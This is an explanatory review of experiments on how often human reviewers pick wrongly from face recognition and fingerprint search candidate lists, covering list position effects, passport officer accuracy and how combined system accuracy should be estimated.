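# Human errors in choosing from face recognition candidate lists

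## How a face search produces a list, and what a reviewer can get wrong

Face recognition software measures how similar two photographs of faces are. Airport gates use it for a one-to-one check, comparing a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. A one-to-many search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and a person decides which of them, if any, shows the individual in the original photograph. Passport offices run such searches to catch fraud, and police forces run them to identify people in camera footage. Only a handful of experiments have measured how often people choose wrongly from these lists and what raises or lowers the error rate.

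### From one photograph to a list

The photograph that starts the search is the probe, and the database is the gallery. Noyes and Hill describe the search in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*. The software finds the face in the probe and converts it into a vector, a row of numbers that describes the face. Current systems do this with deep neural networks, which learn what features help to tell people apart from very large sets of labelled photographs. The software converts the gallery photographs in the same way, measures the angle or distance between the probe's vector and each gallery vector, and expresses the result as a match score. A high score suggests that two photographs show the same person. The software then ranks the gallery faces by score, with 1 for the most similar.

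Searching a gallery of a million faces produces a million scores, so the ranked list needs a cut-off. Usually the operator sets a number, say eight or 200, and the software returns that many top-ranked faces, however low their scores. The operator can instead set a minimum score, and the software then returns every face above it, which may be none. With a fixed number the list is always full, so a full list is no evidence that the person is in the gallery.

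The faces that remain after the cut-off form the candidate list. A reviewer compares them with the probe and either chooses one or answers that none matches.

Software could skip the reviewer and report a match whenever a score passes some threshold. Noyes and Hill illustrate the trade-off with an example system. At a threshold that accepts 10% of pairs of different people, the system rejects 13% of genuine pairs. At a stricter threshold that accepts only 0.1% of pairs of different people, it rejects 53% of genuine pairs. Real passport gates must do much better, since guidelines from Frontex, the European border agency, allow them to reject at most 5% of genuine travellers at that same 0.1%. Even 0.1% is high for a search, because comparing a probe against a million strangers would produce about a thousand false matches.

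Returning a short list allows for this uncertainty, which grows when photographs are poor or were taken many years apart. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, cite a benchmark by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which algorithms searched 1.6 million police photographs. The leading algorithms ranked the right person in the top ten for between 80% and 97% of the people sought. Algorithms have improved a good deal since then, and the strangers they return now look more like the probe. A longer list is still more likely to include the right face, but it also includes more wrong ones.

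Passport fraud checks are a routine use of face search. At the Australian Passport Office, which White and colleagues studied, the probe is the photograph on a new application and the gallery holds the photographs of existing passport holders. The search looks for a passport that already carries the applicant's face under a different name. Most applicants are honest, so the correct decision is nearly always that nobody on the list matches. White and colleagues quote a press estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. The officers in their study checked about 60 lists a day on average.

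In a police investigation, the probe may be a still from a security camera. Noyes and Hill write that, according to a 2018 evaluation, South Wales Police searched such images against a police database and received a list of the 200 most similar faces. The officer reviewing the list cannot know beforehand whether the person on camera is in the database.

Neither setting shows how often reviewers go wrong. In real searches, the identity of the person in the probe often remains unknown. Noyes and Hill point out that the few reports on police trials often treat the operator's verdict as the truth. A mistaken choice then counts as a success. To measure error, researchers have to build lists for which they already know the right answer.

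### Five outcomes

A list is match-present if it contains another photograph of the person in the probe, and match-absent if it does not. Any candidate who is not that person is a foil. The reviewer does not know which kind of list is on the screen. Five outcomes are possible.

| List | Reviewer's answer | Outcome | Points to an innocent person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-present | The true match | Hit | No |
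| Match-present | A foil | Misidentification | Yes |
| Match-present | "None of these" | Miss | No |
| Match-absent | "None of these" | Correct rejection | No |
| Match-absent | Any candidate | False alarm | Yes |

"Innocent" here means only that the chosen person is not the one in the probe. Misidentifications and false alarms are both wrong selections, and both can lead an investigator to the wrong person. A misidentification is doubly harmful because the reviewer also overlooks the right face on the same screen. A miss doesn't lead to a false accusation, but it lets a fraudulent application through or leaves a suspect unidentified.

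A wrong selection does not necessarily decide a case. In the Australian office, officers who suspected fraud passed the case to specialist examiners for a closer comparison. How well a second check protects against error depends on who does it and what they already know, so the error rate at the list stage is not the same as the rate of wrongful accusations.

### Rank and position

A candidate's rank is the place the algorithm assigns by match score, and the candidate's position is the place on the reviewer's screen. In the simplest display the two are the same, so the rank 1 candidate appears in position 1, the rank 2 candidate in position 2, and so on. If someone shuffles the list first, the rank 1 candidate may appear in position 6, and if the match scores are hidden, the reviewer can't tell from the screen that this is the algorithm's top candidate.

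The distinction between rank and position matters because reviewers of an unshuffled list may choose the top face too often for several reasons. That face may look most like the probe, which is roughly why it ranks first. Reviewers may also start at the top and stop at the first acceptable face, or defer to the software because they know it puts its strongest candidate first. An unshuffled list cannot separate these explanations. If reviewers still prefer the rank 1 face when the list is shuffled and the scores are hidden, the preference has to come from the faces themselves. If they still favour position 1 in a shuffled list, the cause is the layout or their belief about what the layout means.

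White and colleagues tested passport officers on lists from the officers' own software, and shuffled every list. To make the match-present lists, they took eight foils returned by the software and replaced the lowest-scoring one with an earlier photograph of the applicant. These lists therefore included the true match whatever rank a real search would have given it. The experiment measures what people do once the right face is on the screen, not how often a search puts it there.

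### Reading an accuracy figure

Experimenters usually report accuracy as the share of all lists that people answered correctly, counting both hits and correct rejections. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates each list held and how many of the lists were match-absent.

If each list has eight candidates and half the lists are match-absent, as in the passport study, a reviewer who always answers "none" without looking scores 50%, getting every match-absent list right and every match-present list wrong. A reviewer who picks at random from the nine possible answers, the eight faces and "none", is right about 11% of the time on either kind of list. A score of 50% is therefore far better than guessing but no better than never choosing anyone. A reviewer who always picks a face cannot score above 50% either.

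A reviewer's accuracy can be misleadingly high when few lists contain a match. If one list in 400 contained a match, a reviewer who always answered "none" would be right 99.75% of the time but would miss every match.

Even with the mix of lists fixed, reviewers with the same total score can behave very differently. If half the lists contain a match, a reviewer with 70% hits and 70% correct rejections scores 70% overall. A cautious reviewer with 40% hits and 100% correct rejections gets the same score, as does an eager reviewer with 95% hits and 45% correct rejections. On match-absent lists, the cautious reviewer never selects a stranger, while the eager one does so 55% of the time.

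Some researchers therefore add two measures from signal detection theory, a statistical framework that separates the ability to tell matches from non-matches from the readiness to choose. Bobak, Hancock and Bate (2015), in *Super‐recognisers in Action*, calculate them from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.7) is about 0.52. A larger d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is negative when reviewers lean towards choosing a face and positive when they lean towards answering "none".

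These measures suit yes-or-no tasks better than lists. The formulas have no separate term for misidentifications, which Bobak and colleagues implicitly acknowledge when they note that five kinds of response are unusual for this sort of analysis. Guessing also no longer gives a d′ of zero. The random picker with eight candidates has an H of 11% and an F of 89%, which gives a d′ of about −2.4. The separate rates for match-present and match-absent lists remain the most informative measures.

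### Ten photographs from the same day

Researchers usually compare later results with those of an experiment that involved no face recognition software. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999) tested how well people can match a stranger's face from video to a photograph, a question that the spread of security cameras had made urgent for the courts. They paired each target face, taken from high-quality video, with an array of photographs. In their first experiment, half of the arrays contained the target.

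Each array held ten faces, and participants had to decide whether the target was among them and, if so, which he was. *Processing Unfamiliar Faces* (Megreya, 2005), a doctoral thesis supervised by one of the original researchers, lists the conditions that favoured participants: good lighting, a very similar full-face pose, no time limit and nothing to remember, since target and array were visible together. Participants knew that half the arrays would not contain the target. The researchers had taken both sets of pictures on the same day, so nobody had aged, gained weight or changed his hair. The pictures differed mainly in the camera used, a video camera for the targets and a studio camera for the arrays.

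About 30% of answers were still wrong. Megreya reports, in round numbers, 70% hits, 20% misses and 10% misidentifications on match-present arrays. On match-absent arrays, people wrongly chose somebody about 30% of the time. Never choosing would have scored 50% here too, and picking at random among the eleven possible answers about 9%. On these rounded rates, d′ is about 1.05 and c is zero, so the participants as a group had no bias towards choosing a face or answering "none".

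The two error rates are similar but involve different kinds of error. Most errors on match-present arrays were misses, while every error on match-absent arrays was choosing an innocent man. At these rates, 100 arrays, half of each kind, would produce 35 hits, 5 misidentifications and 15 false alarms. Participants would have chosen a face 55 times and been wrong 20 times, or in 36% of their choices.

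That last figure depends heavily on the share of lists that contain a match. If the same rates held where one list in 400 contained a match, reviewers would produce about 120 false alarms for at most one hit. The rates would probably change, however. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies of photo-ID checks in which people detected mismatches less well when mismatches were rare, and they suspect that reviewers who seldom see a true match would miss more of them. The calculation shows how a false alarm rate that sounds tolerable in a balanced experiment could overwhelm an office where matches are rare, but it does not predict what such an office would see.

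Bruce and colleagues tested what made the task difficult. Accuracy fell further when the target's viewpoint or expression differed from those in the array. Participants still made many errors when every array contained the target, which removed the risk of a false alarm. Those who could replay a short video clip as often as they liked did only slightly better than those with a still image; Megreya puts the video group's hit rate at 79%. A fourth experiment found that people relied mostly on the outer features of the face, such as the hair. If anything, this makes the main result look worse, because hair helps in matching two pictures from the same afternoon but is a poor cue for photographs from different years.

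Later studies found similar results. Megreya and Burton (2008), in *Matching Faces to Photographs*, repeated the task in Egypt with new faces and 100 students, half of whom saw the target in person beside the screen. The students made roughly 70% hits and about 35% false alarms, and seeing the target in person gave no advantage. Bobak and colleagues reused the 1999 pictures, with targets turned 30 degrees from the camera. Their 20 ordinary participants made 81% hits, 10% misses and 9% misidentifications, with false alarms on 35% of match-absent arrays. Their average response bias (c) was −0.25, a mild leaning towards choosing a face.

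Correct rejections varied widely among those 20 people, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so some rarely chose a stranger and others did so very often. Bobak and colleagues also tested seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional memory for faces, who made 94% hits and 92% correct rejections. The group was small, and the researchers had selected it for talent. Still, its scores show that the photographs held enough information for the right answer nearly every time, though most people failed to use it.

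The 1999 task, however, is easier than a real face search. People picked the foils by eye from small databases. An algorithm that searches a million or more passport photographs can find strangers who resemble the probe far more closely, because there are more strangers to choose from. The task also had no time gap between the photographs. Bobak and colleagues cite a later experiment in which accuracy dropped by about 15% when the photographs were taken months apart, and an adult's Australian passport photograph can be ten years old.

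The arrays also had no computed ranking. In the version that Bobak and colleagues used, the target appeared equally often in each of the ten positions, and a face's position gave no information about how closely it resembled the target, so participants had only the faces to go on.

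## 2011: fingerprint examiners and the order of the list

The first experiment on whether people trust the top of a ranked list too much used fingerprints. Dror and Wertheim moved the true match up and down ranked lists and recorded how working examiners judged it. They described the work in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), a report for the US National Institute of Justice. With colleagues, they published the main experiment in a journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012).

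An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) works much like a face search, but it starts from a latent mark, a partial and often smudged print left at a crime scene.

### Test lists among ordinary casework

Twenty-three examiners took part without knowing it. All did casework in forensic laboratories and could testify as experts in court, and 11 held a professional certificate. They received the test lists through the software they used for remote casework, so they treated the lists as real. This is a rare strength, since people who know they are in a study of bias may work differently.

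The researchers chose 160 latent marks of medium or low quality, because context sways examiners more when a print is ambiguous. They searched each mark against a database of just over 3,000 people, and kept 10 candidates for half the marks and 20 for the other half. They made five versions of each list. One had no match, and the others had the true match at the top, high in the list (position 2 of 10 or 3 of 20), low (position 8 or 15) or at the bottom. Different examiners received different versions, so the researchers could compare verdicts on the same pair of prints at different list positions.

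Examiners had to call every candidate an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after they had found a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200 over 3,680 lists.

According to the method section, most lists had no match, as in real searches, but the counts in the results show an almost even split, with 1,832 match-present lists and 1,848 match-absent ones. The error percentages correspond to whole numbers of errors if 920 of the match-present lists had the match at the top and 304 had it at each of the other three places. The top position therefore held the match far more often than any other. Most real hits also come from the top, so examiners had good reason to look hardest there.

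### Position made little difference to missed matches

Examiners missed the true match in 502 of the 1,832 lists that contained it (27.4%), either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive. The table gives the miss rates by position, with the two list lengths combined.

| Place of the true match | Lists | Called inconclusive | Excluded | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 12.1% | 14.1% | 26.2% |
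| High | 304 | 12.2% | 16.1% | 28.3% |
| Low | 304 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 304 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 26.3% |

Examiners missed the match about as often when it was at the top of the list as at the bottom. The differences between the four places were not statistically significant (p = .336), meaning chance alone would produce differences this large in about a third of such experiments. Examiners also missed the match about as often in lists of 10 (27.0%) as in lists of 20 (27.8%).

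The three lower places together had a miss rate of 28.6%, 2.4 percentage points above the top place. The margin of error on that gap is about four points either way, if each list counts as independent. The results are therefore consistent with position having no effect or a modest one, but not a large one.

Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was in position 1 than when the same print was anywhere else in the list. The researchers assigned positions at random, so position must have caused the difference, but the reason is less clear. Examiners may have looked more carefully at the top candidate because they expected it to match. But if they worked down the list in order, they also spent part of that time getting to know the latent mark, as they would have with any candidate that came first.

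Examiners missed more matches when they spent less time comparing the prints, especially when the match was below the top of the list. In the model, halving the time spent on the true match raised the odds of missing it by about 50% when it was lower in the list and about 24% when it was at the top (assuming the model uses natural logarithms). The model therefore predicts more misses in the lower positions than at the top when examiners work quickly, with the gap closing as they take longer. Dror and colleagues write in their abstract that position affected false exclusions and false inconclusives, but they do not mention that it had no overall effect.

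The result for quick comparisons calls for caution because nobody assigned the comparison times. An examiner who recognises a match may spend extra minutes confirming it, while one who overlooks it moves on, so the miss may cause the short comparison rather than result from it. Dror and Wertheim say that their data show only a correlation. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 121 examiners over 1,444 difficult comparisons. They also found that missed identifications went with shorter comparisons, as well as with fewer regions visited, but that evidence is correlational too.

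The result also failed to repeat in the report's third experiment, where Dror and Wertheim again moved the match up and down the list, this time with new prints and altered scores. Position had no significant effect on misses (p = .884) or comparison time (p = .299). In the model of misses, the relation between time and position ran in the opposite direction, which the researchers called surprising. Misses rose as examiners took longer, especially when the match was below the top. The researchers had selected that model from many combinations of variables, so it is weak evidence for a reversal, but it is still a reason not to treat the first result as settled.

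### False identifications clustered at the top

Examiners wrongly identified a foil 49 times in the main experiment, or in 0.09% of all comparisons. That percentage is misleadingly low because a list can contain at most one match, so even an examiner who identified one foil on every list would have an error rate of only 6.7%. Face studies usually count errors per list, which would make the rate at most 1.3%.

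These errors were concentrated in positions 1 and 2. Dror and Wertheim used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a false identification changed with position. Each step down the list lowered the odds by 35% in lists of 10 (coefficient −0.438) and by 42% in lists of 20 (coefficient −0.547). A candidate in position 1 had nearly six times the odds of one in position 5 in a list of 10, and about nine times the odds in a list of 20.

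False identifications were rare even in position 1, where the modelled chance of one was about 1 in 155 for lists of 10 and 1 in 270 for lists of 20.

Most of the 49 errors occurred on lists that did not contain the match. The regression results imply that 17 occurred on lists that did, 13 of them in lists of 10 and four in lists of 20. In all four cases from the longer lists, the true match was further down the list than the foil the examiner identified. Errors clustered less strongly near the top in the 13 cases from the shorter lists, where each step down reduced the odds of an error by about 16% and the trend was not statistically significant (p = .087).

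Some of the 49 false identifications may have been accidental. Examiners knew that a list could hold only one match, yet they recorded two or more identifications on some lists. Examiners told the researchers that this probably came from double-clicking or from pressing the wrong button out of habit. Excluding every false identification on those lists removes 37 of the 49. The remaining 12 still tended to be near the top of the list, significantly in lists of 10 (p = .007) and less clearly in lists of 20 (p = .090).

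Dror and Wertheim were reluctant to discard the 37, since careless clicking might be more common where examiners expect a match. That is reasonable, but discarding them greatly changes the results for the lists that contained the match. Without them, all four errors in the longer lists disappear, and the regression implies that only three remain in the shorter ones. On the lists with several identifications, the examiner may have identified the true match as well as the foil. The evidence that examiners chose a foil near the top and overlooked the match below it therefore consists of about three clear cases.

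### Were the top foils also the closest lookalikes?

As with any unshuffled list, errors at the top may reflect resemblance and not position. Shuffling the foils would have separated the two explanations.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) states that the researchers randomised the order of the search results, and that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top, whether or not it matched. According to the method section of the 2011 report, however, the researchers ran the search and inserted the match at set places in the resulting list. They mention no shuffling of the foils in this experiment, and the journal abstract refers only to moving the matching print. Examiners also did not identify the true match significantly more often when it was at the top.

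Dror and Wertheim concede that when a list lacks the true match, an examiner who identifies the top foil may simply have picked the most similar print available. But the true match, when it is on the list, is more similar than the foil. They argue that if resemblance alone caused the errors, false identifications would occur only on lists without the match.

This doesn't follow, because it assumes that examiners can see that the true match is the closest print. They failed to identify it in more than a quarter of the lists, even when it was at the top. Once an examiner has failed to recognise the match, the most similar foil is the most tempting candidate left, and it is usually near the top. The examiners also gave a separate verdict on each candidate, so someone who accepted the foil in position 1 had not necessarily preferred it to the match in position 15.

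The four errors in the longer lists add little evidence of a bias towards the top. About half the match-present lists had the match in position 1, where no foil could be above it. If the errors were independent of the match's position, all four would occur in the other half about one time in 16. Even without a bias towards the top, false identifications would tend to occur in lists with a lower match, because an examiner who has already found the match at the top has no reason to identify anyone else.

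### What happened when the scores changed

The second and third experiments tested whether examiners respond to the scores. Each used new prints and the same general design. In some lists the researchers spread the scores further apart, so that the top candidates stood out more. This had no significant overall effect on missed matches in either experiment (p = .186 and p = .467). Dror and Wertheim conclude in their abstract that the scores of the matching prints did not affect examiners, but later in the report they say more cautiously that the effects were weaker than those of ranking.

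The second and third experiments fit the more cautious version better. In the second, examiners missed fewer true matches when those matches had high scores, particularly in quick comparisons, and the researchers suggest that hurried examiners deferred to the score. In the third, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores. Changing the spread of the scores may have been too subtle a test of whether people use them.

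These experiments also came closer to testing the effect of position. The second experiment's method section mentions only a change in the scores, but its results compare lists in their original order with "reordered" lists, which paired each score with a random print. The top candidate in a reordered list is therefore no more likely than any other to be the closest lookalike.

Examiners made 31 false identifications in the second experiment, and these again clustered strongly at the top of the list. Sixteen of them were in lists of 10, where the odds of an error were about 3.4 times as high on reordered lists as on lists in the original order, so most of those 16 probably came from reordered lists. That the errors still clustered at the top is the best hint in the report that examiners make more errors there regardless of resemblance.

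This is only a hint, because Dror and Wertheim do not separately report the positions of the errors on reordered lists, and they had too few errors to test whether reordering changed the effect of position. The 31 errors may include misclicks. The top candidate also had the highest score, so any pull toward it could have come from the displayed score rather than its position. In lists of 20, reordering had no significant effect on false identifications.

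### A small gallery

Dror and Wertheim warn against reading their results as error rates for real casework. They designed the study to test the effect of position, and the prints may not represent those that examiners normally see. The miss rate also depended on which prints they chose. Each experiment used a different set, and the rate was 27.4% in the first, 24.8% in the second and 15.6% in the third.

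A review of fingerprint research by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) reports that examiners wrongly excluded between 2.9% and 28% of matching prints and wrongly identified between 0 and 2.6% of non-matching ones as matches. The AAAS definition of a wrong exclusion leaves out inconclusive verdicts, so the comparable figure from the main experiment is the share of true matches that examiners excluded outright, about 15%. On both measures, the 23 examiners were within the ranges found in other studies.

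The small gallery is a greater obstacle to generalising. A search of 3,000 people will turn up few near-matches, while operational systems search tens of millions of prints. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, point out that the chance of a false discovery grows with the number of comparisons, including those made in database searches. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, likewise expect larger databases to put more near-matches on candidate lists.

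The best-known example is Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Oregon. According to AAAS, three FBI examiners and an independent examiner wrongly identified him as the source of a print on a bag of detonators after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The authorities held him for two weeks before investigators found a man whose print matched better. Dror and Wertheim say such a similar print turned up because the system could search tens of millions of prints. Their experiment could not measure how often examiners accept a print that similar.

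### From fingerprints to faces

The fingerprint error rates do not apply to faces. The examiners were specialists who gave each candidate a separate verdict and could answer "inconclusive." The participants in the 1999 face study and the passport officers whom White and colleagues tested had to choose one face or reject the whole list. Separate verdicts prevent the kind of miss that could occur when a reviewer can choose only one face and picks a convincing foil at the top of the list instead of the true match.

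The possible effect on attention applies more easily to face recognition, because it depends on what people expect from a ranked list and not on what it contains. Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of hits are at rank 1, examiners may pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them. Reviewers have the same incentive wherever face recognition software usually ranks the right person first. The incentive would be stronger if they could stop after finding a match, which the 2011 study did not allow.

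Looking mostly at the top of the list can also be sensible. Dror and Wertheim pointed out that an accurate ranking helps examiners decide where to spend time, and they did not recommend hiding the ranking without evidence that this would improve decisions. A test with faces, which researchers took up in 2025, would have to vary the positions of both the match and the foils, and record errors separately for lists with and without the right person.

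## 2015: passport officers tested on lists from their own software

The fingerprint experiments had measured how examiners treat a ranked list. In 2015, White and colleagues published the first test of how often people choose wrongly from a list of faces picked by software. They used real passport photographs, the Australian Passport Office's own software, and officers who worked with it every day. They had reason to expect poor results, because White, Kemp and colleagues had found in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014) that officers accepted 14% of photo-ID cards that showed someone other than the person standing in front of them. The officers also did no better than the general public on a standard face-matching test.

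### How the researchers built the lists

The researchers began with a random sample of 20,000 Australians who had agreed to the use of their photographs in research and had an earlier passport application on file. They left out 5,810 people who wore glasses or had their mouth open. From the rest they drew 408 children aged 6 to 13, 408 adolescents and young adults aged 14 to 22, and 408 adults aged 40 to 47, with equal numbers of males and females in each group.

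The software, Cognitec's DBScan, used the photograph from each person's application as the probe. It searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight strangers who looked most like the applicant. Those eight made up the match-absent list. For the match-present list, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with the applicant's earlier photograph. This left the seven strangers who would have appeared beside the true match in a real list of eight. The researchers then shuffled the positions.

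The true match was usually an old photograph. An adult's Australian passport lasts up to ten years and a child's lasts five. The average gap between the two photographs was 9.7 years for adults, 6.3 for adolescents and 6.2 for children. In the 1999 line-up test, the two pictures were taken on the same day.

Each participant saw each applicant only once, with a list that either did or did not contain a match, chosen at random. Half the lists contained a match. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

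### Students did worse than if they had chosen nobody

In the first experiment, 36 students with no training checked 300 lists each. The researchers excluded six others who did not finish within the hour. The students had no time limit for each list, but the session lasted about 50 minutes, so they spent an average of at most ten seconds on each list of eight faces.

The students answered correctly on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. That is well above guessing, so they got useful information from the faces. But they chose wrong faces so often that they would have scored higher, at 50%, by never choosing a face.

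Students found the true match most often for adults, less often for adolescents and least often for children. They picked a foil instead of the match more often for both younger groups than for adults, and with children they also more often answered "none" when the match was there. They made more errors with children even though the children's photographs were taken about three and a half years closer together than the adults'. White and colleagues attribute the extra errors to growth, which is plausible, since the average child was about four in the old photograph and ten in the new one.

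White and colleagues also write that younger faces were harder only when the match was on the list, but students made somewhat fewer correct rejections for adolescents than for either children or adults. The software may have found closer lookalikes for adolescents. Since each age group had its own foils, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of growth.

Software has trouble with the same faces. In its benchmark of that period, the US standards institute, NIST, found that algorithms identified older people more accurately than younger ones. Algorithms have improved enormously since, but *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), still lists children and long-term ageing among the causes of the remaining errors, along with injury and very poor image quality.

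It is hard to say how much of the students' error came from ageing, because nobody varied the gap between photographs while keeping the people the same. White and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors rose by 20% once photographs were more than a year apart. But ageing can only explain errors on match-present lists, because a foil is a stranger however old the photograph is, and the students also did badly on lists that contained only strangers. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the foils, which the software had picked from a far larger pool than the 1999 researchers had.

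### Officers who did this daily scored no better

Students might lack practice, so the second experiment tested people who had plenty. Twenty-four were facial reviewers, passport officers who mainly decided whether applicants were eligible and checked candidate lists as part of that work. They had received little training in comparing faces. Seven were facial examiners, who investigated the cases that reviewers flagged and spent much of their day comparing faces in detail. Some also gave evidence in court. The comparison group was 48 untrained students and members of the public.

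The researchers built new lists from 720 applicants in the same way. Because the officers took the test during working hours, each person checked only 180 lists and had to answer within 18 seconds.

Facial reviewers were right on 48.1% of the lists and untrained people on 47.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Examiners were right on 69.1%. A press release from the University of New South Wales, *Expert passport officers better at detecting fraud using face recognition technology* (2015), describes the examiners as "20 percent more accurate", but the gap is about 21 percentage points. Examiners made about 40% fewer errors than reviewers.

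An accuracy of 48% could come from people choosing too readily or from people overlooking matches, and the two errors have very different consequences. The text of the 2015 paper reports how the groups differed on each outcome but not the rates themselves, which have to be estimated from its other figures. Half the lists contained a match, so the reviewers' hit and correct rejection rates must add up to 96.2%, twice their overall accuracy. Their average response bias (c) was −0.03. Putting both figures into the formula for c gives a hit rate of about 49% and a false alarm rate of about 53%.

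In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, White wrote that the average person in the 2015 study chose the wrong person 40% of the time. If he meant 40% of all lists, reviewers and untrained people misidentified a foil on about a quarter of match-present lists and missed the match on another quarter. Examiners' misidentification rate was 20 percentage points lower than the others'.

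| Outcome (estimated) | Untrained people | Facial reviewers | Facial examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match-present lists** | | | |
| Hit | 51% | 49% | 67% |
| Misidentification | about 25% | about 25% | about 5% |
| Miss | about 25% | about 25% | about 28% |
| **Match-absent lists** | | | |
| Correct rejection | 44% | 47% | 71% |
| False alarm | 56% | 53% | 29% |

These estimates are within about two points of the differences that White and colleagues report for hits and correct rejections. The split between misidentifications and misses is less certain because it depends on what White meant by 40%.

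On these figures, reviewers were wrong about six times in ten when they picked a face from a list in this test. Examiners' picks were wrong about one time in three, close to the rate for ordinary people in the much easier 1999 test.

### Examiners made fewer wrong selections but as many misses

Examiners were more accurate because they picked the wrong person less often. They made fewer false alarms on lists without a match and fewer misidentifications on lists with one. They wrongly answered "none" on lists with a match about as often as everyone else.

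Greater caution alone does not explain the examiners' results, because it would have lowered their hits along with their wrong selections, and their hits were 18 points higher. The measure of response bias also did not differ significantly between the groups. Where other people settled on a convincing stranger, examiners seem to have more often noticed the mismatch and gone on to find the right face. White and colleagues suggest that the examiners' expertise may lie in detecting differences between faces.

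With only seven examiners, though, "no significant difference" in misses is weak evidence that examiners and reviewers miss matches equally often. Either group could be somewhat better, and a test this small would probably not show it.

When a reviewer at the passport office flags an honest applicant, the case goes to a specialist examiner, who is better at rejecting that kind of mistake. This second check can therefore remove many wrong selections. It cannot recover a missed match, because examiners don't see cases in which the reviewer answered "none".

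The examiners' lead fits other research. The review *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* covers 29 published comparisons, 12 of which found no significant difference between professionals and novices. This suggests that doing the job every day is not enough to make people good at it. But in a later test with pairs of photographs, described in the article from UNSW, specialist groups of examiners had error rates below 10%, while students averaged over 30%.

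That later test also included reviewers, who did far better than the students. They were face identification specialists who made quicker decisions than examiners did, for example on visa applications, whereas the 2015 reviewers were general passport staff. The same job title can describe people with very different skills, so a result for "reviewers" in one organisation may not hold in another.

### Some officers were very good, but not because of long service

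Individual officers scored from 20% to 85%. A score of 20% is remarkably low when half the lists have no match. That officer could have correctly rejected at most 40% of the match-absent lists, even if they never found a match in the other lists, and so must have picked a stranger from at least 60% of them.

The reviewers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, with an average of 8.2 years. Those with longer service were not more accurate. The correlation between length of service and accuracy was −0.25 among the 24 reviewers, which is not statistically significant, and zero among the seven examiners. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience, but a strong one is unlikely.

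Years in a job are also a crude measure of practice. Reviewers checked about 60 lists a day, but almost none contained a match, and an officer who misses a fraudulent application will usually never find out. White and colleagues cite studies in which people got better at matching faces when told whether their answers were right. Daily work at the passport office probably gave reviewers very little of this feedback.

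White therefore recommended that employers test applicants on faces and hire the ones who do well. According to the press release, the passport office had recently begun to do so because of his research.

### A surprising result for ethnicity

People usually find it harder to match faces of an ethnicity other than their own. White and colleagues had not planned to study this, but their applicants were diverse enough to check for it afterwards. Three judges coded the ethnicity of the 720 applicants. Participants were slightly more accurate on the lists for the 133 non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than on those for the 587 Caucasian applicants (48.1%). They wrongly selected foils less often on the lists for non-Caucasian applicants, mainly because they made fewer misidentifications.

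White and colleagues suspect that the gallery explains this result. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had far more Caucasian faces to search and could find closer lookalikes. They say they are not certain, and the comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. If they are right, the result could reverse in a country whose database has a different make-up, and it is not evidence that face searches are generally safer for minorities.

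### Does human error halve the accuracy of the system?

In the NIST benchmark with 1.6 million police photographs, the algorithm that White and colleagues used had put the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches. Reviewers in the study made an error on about one list in two. White and colleagues therefore wrote that one could estimate the accuracy of the whole system by halving the benchmark score, which gives 45%. Other researchers accepted the general point, and *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites the study as showing that the reviewers limited the algorithm's success.

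The trouble with halving is that the two figures measure different things. The benchmark's 90% covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. The reviewers' 48% also includes their answers to match-absent lists, where there was nobody to find. The chance that software and reviewer together find someone who is in the gallery is

P(found) = P(true match in the top eight) × P(reviewer chooses it when it is on the list)

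The right multiplier is therefore the reviewers' hit rate, estimated at 49%. At that rate, the system would find 0.90 × 0.49, or about 44%, of the people it should find.

That is almost exactly what halving gives, but only because the reviewers' hit rate happened to be close to their overall accuracy. The two methods give different results when people favour one answer, most clearly when someone answers "none" to everything.

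| Who checks the list | Overall accuracy | Hit rate | 90% × accuracy | 90% × hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial reviewers | 48% | 49% | 43% | 44% |
| Facial examiners | 69% | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Someone who always answers "none" | 50% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

By the halving method, a person who never identifies anybody would catch 45% of fraudulent applicants.

The corrected calculation still assumes that the matches the software finds are no easier for people than the ones it misses. The researchers put the true match on the list whether or not the software would have ranked it in the top eight. If the same photographs are hard for both people and software, as seems to be the case with children, a larger share of the reviewers' hits would be matches that the software would also have found. In the extreme case, reviewers would recognise only matches that the software would have found, and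 the system would find 49%. The plausible range is therefore roughly 44% to 49%, if the 90% figure holds for these photographs.

The benchmark results may not fully apply to White's test, because the benchmark used police photographs of adults, while a third of the applicants in the test were children. However, Grother and Ngan (2014) chose the police and visa photographs in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* partly to approximate searches of passport and licence databases. Database size probably matters little, since NIST reports that a tenfold increase raised the rate of missed matches by a factor of only about 1.2.

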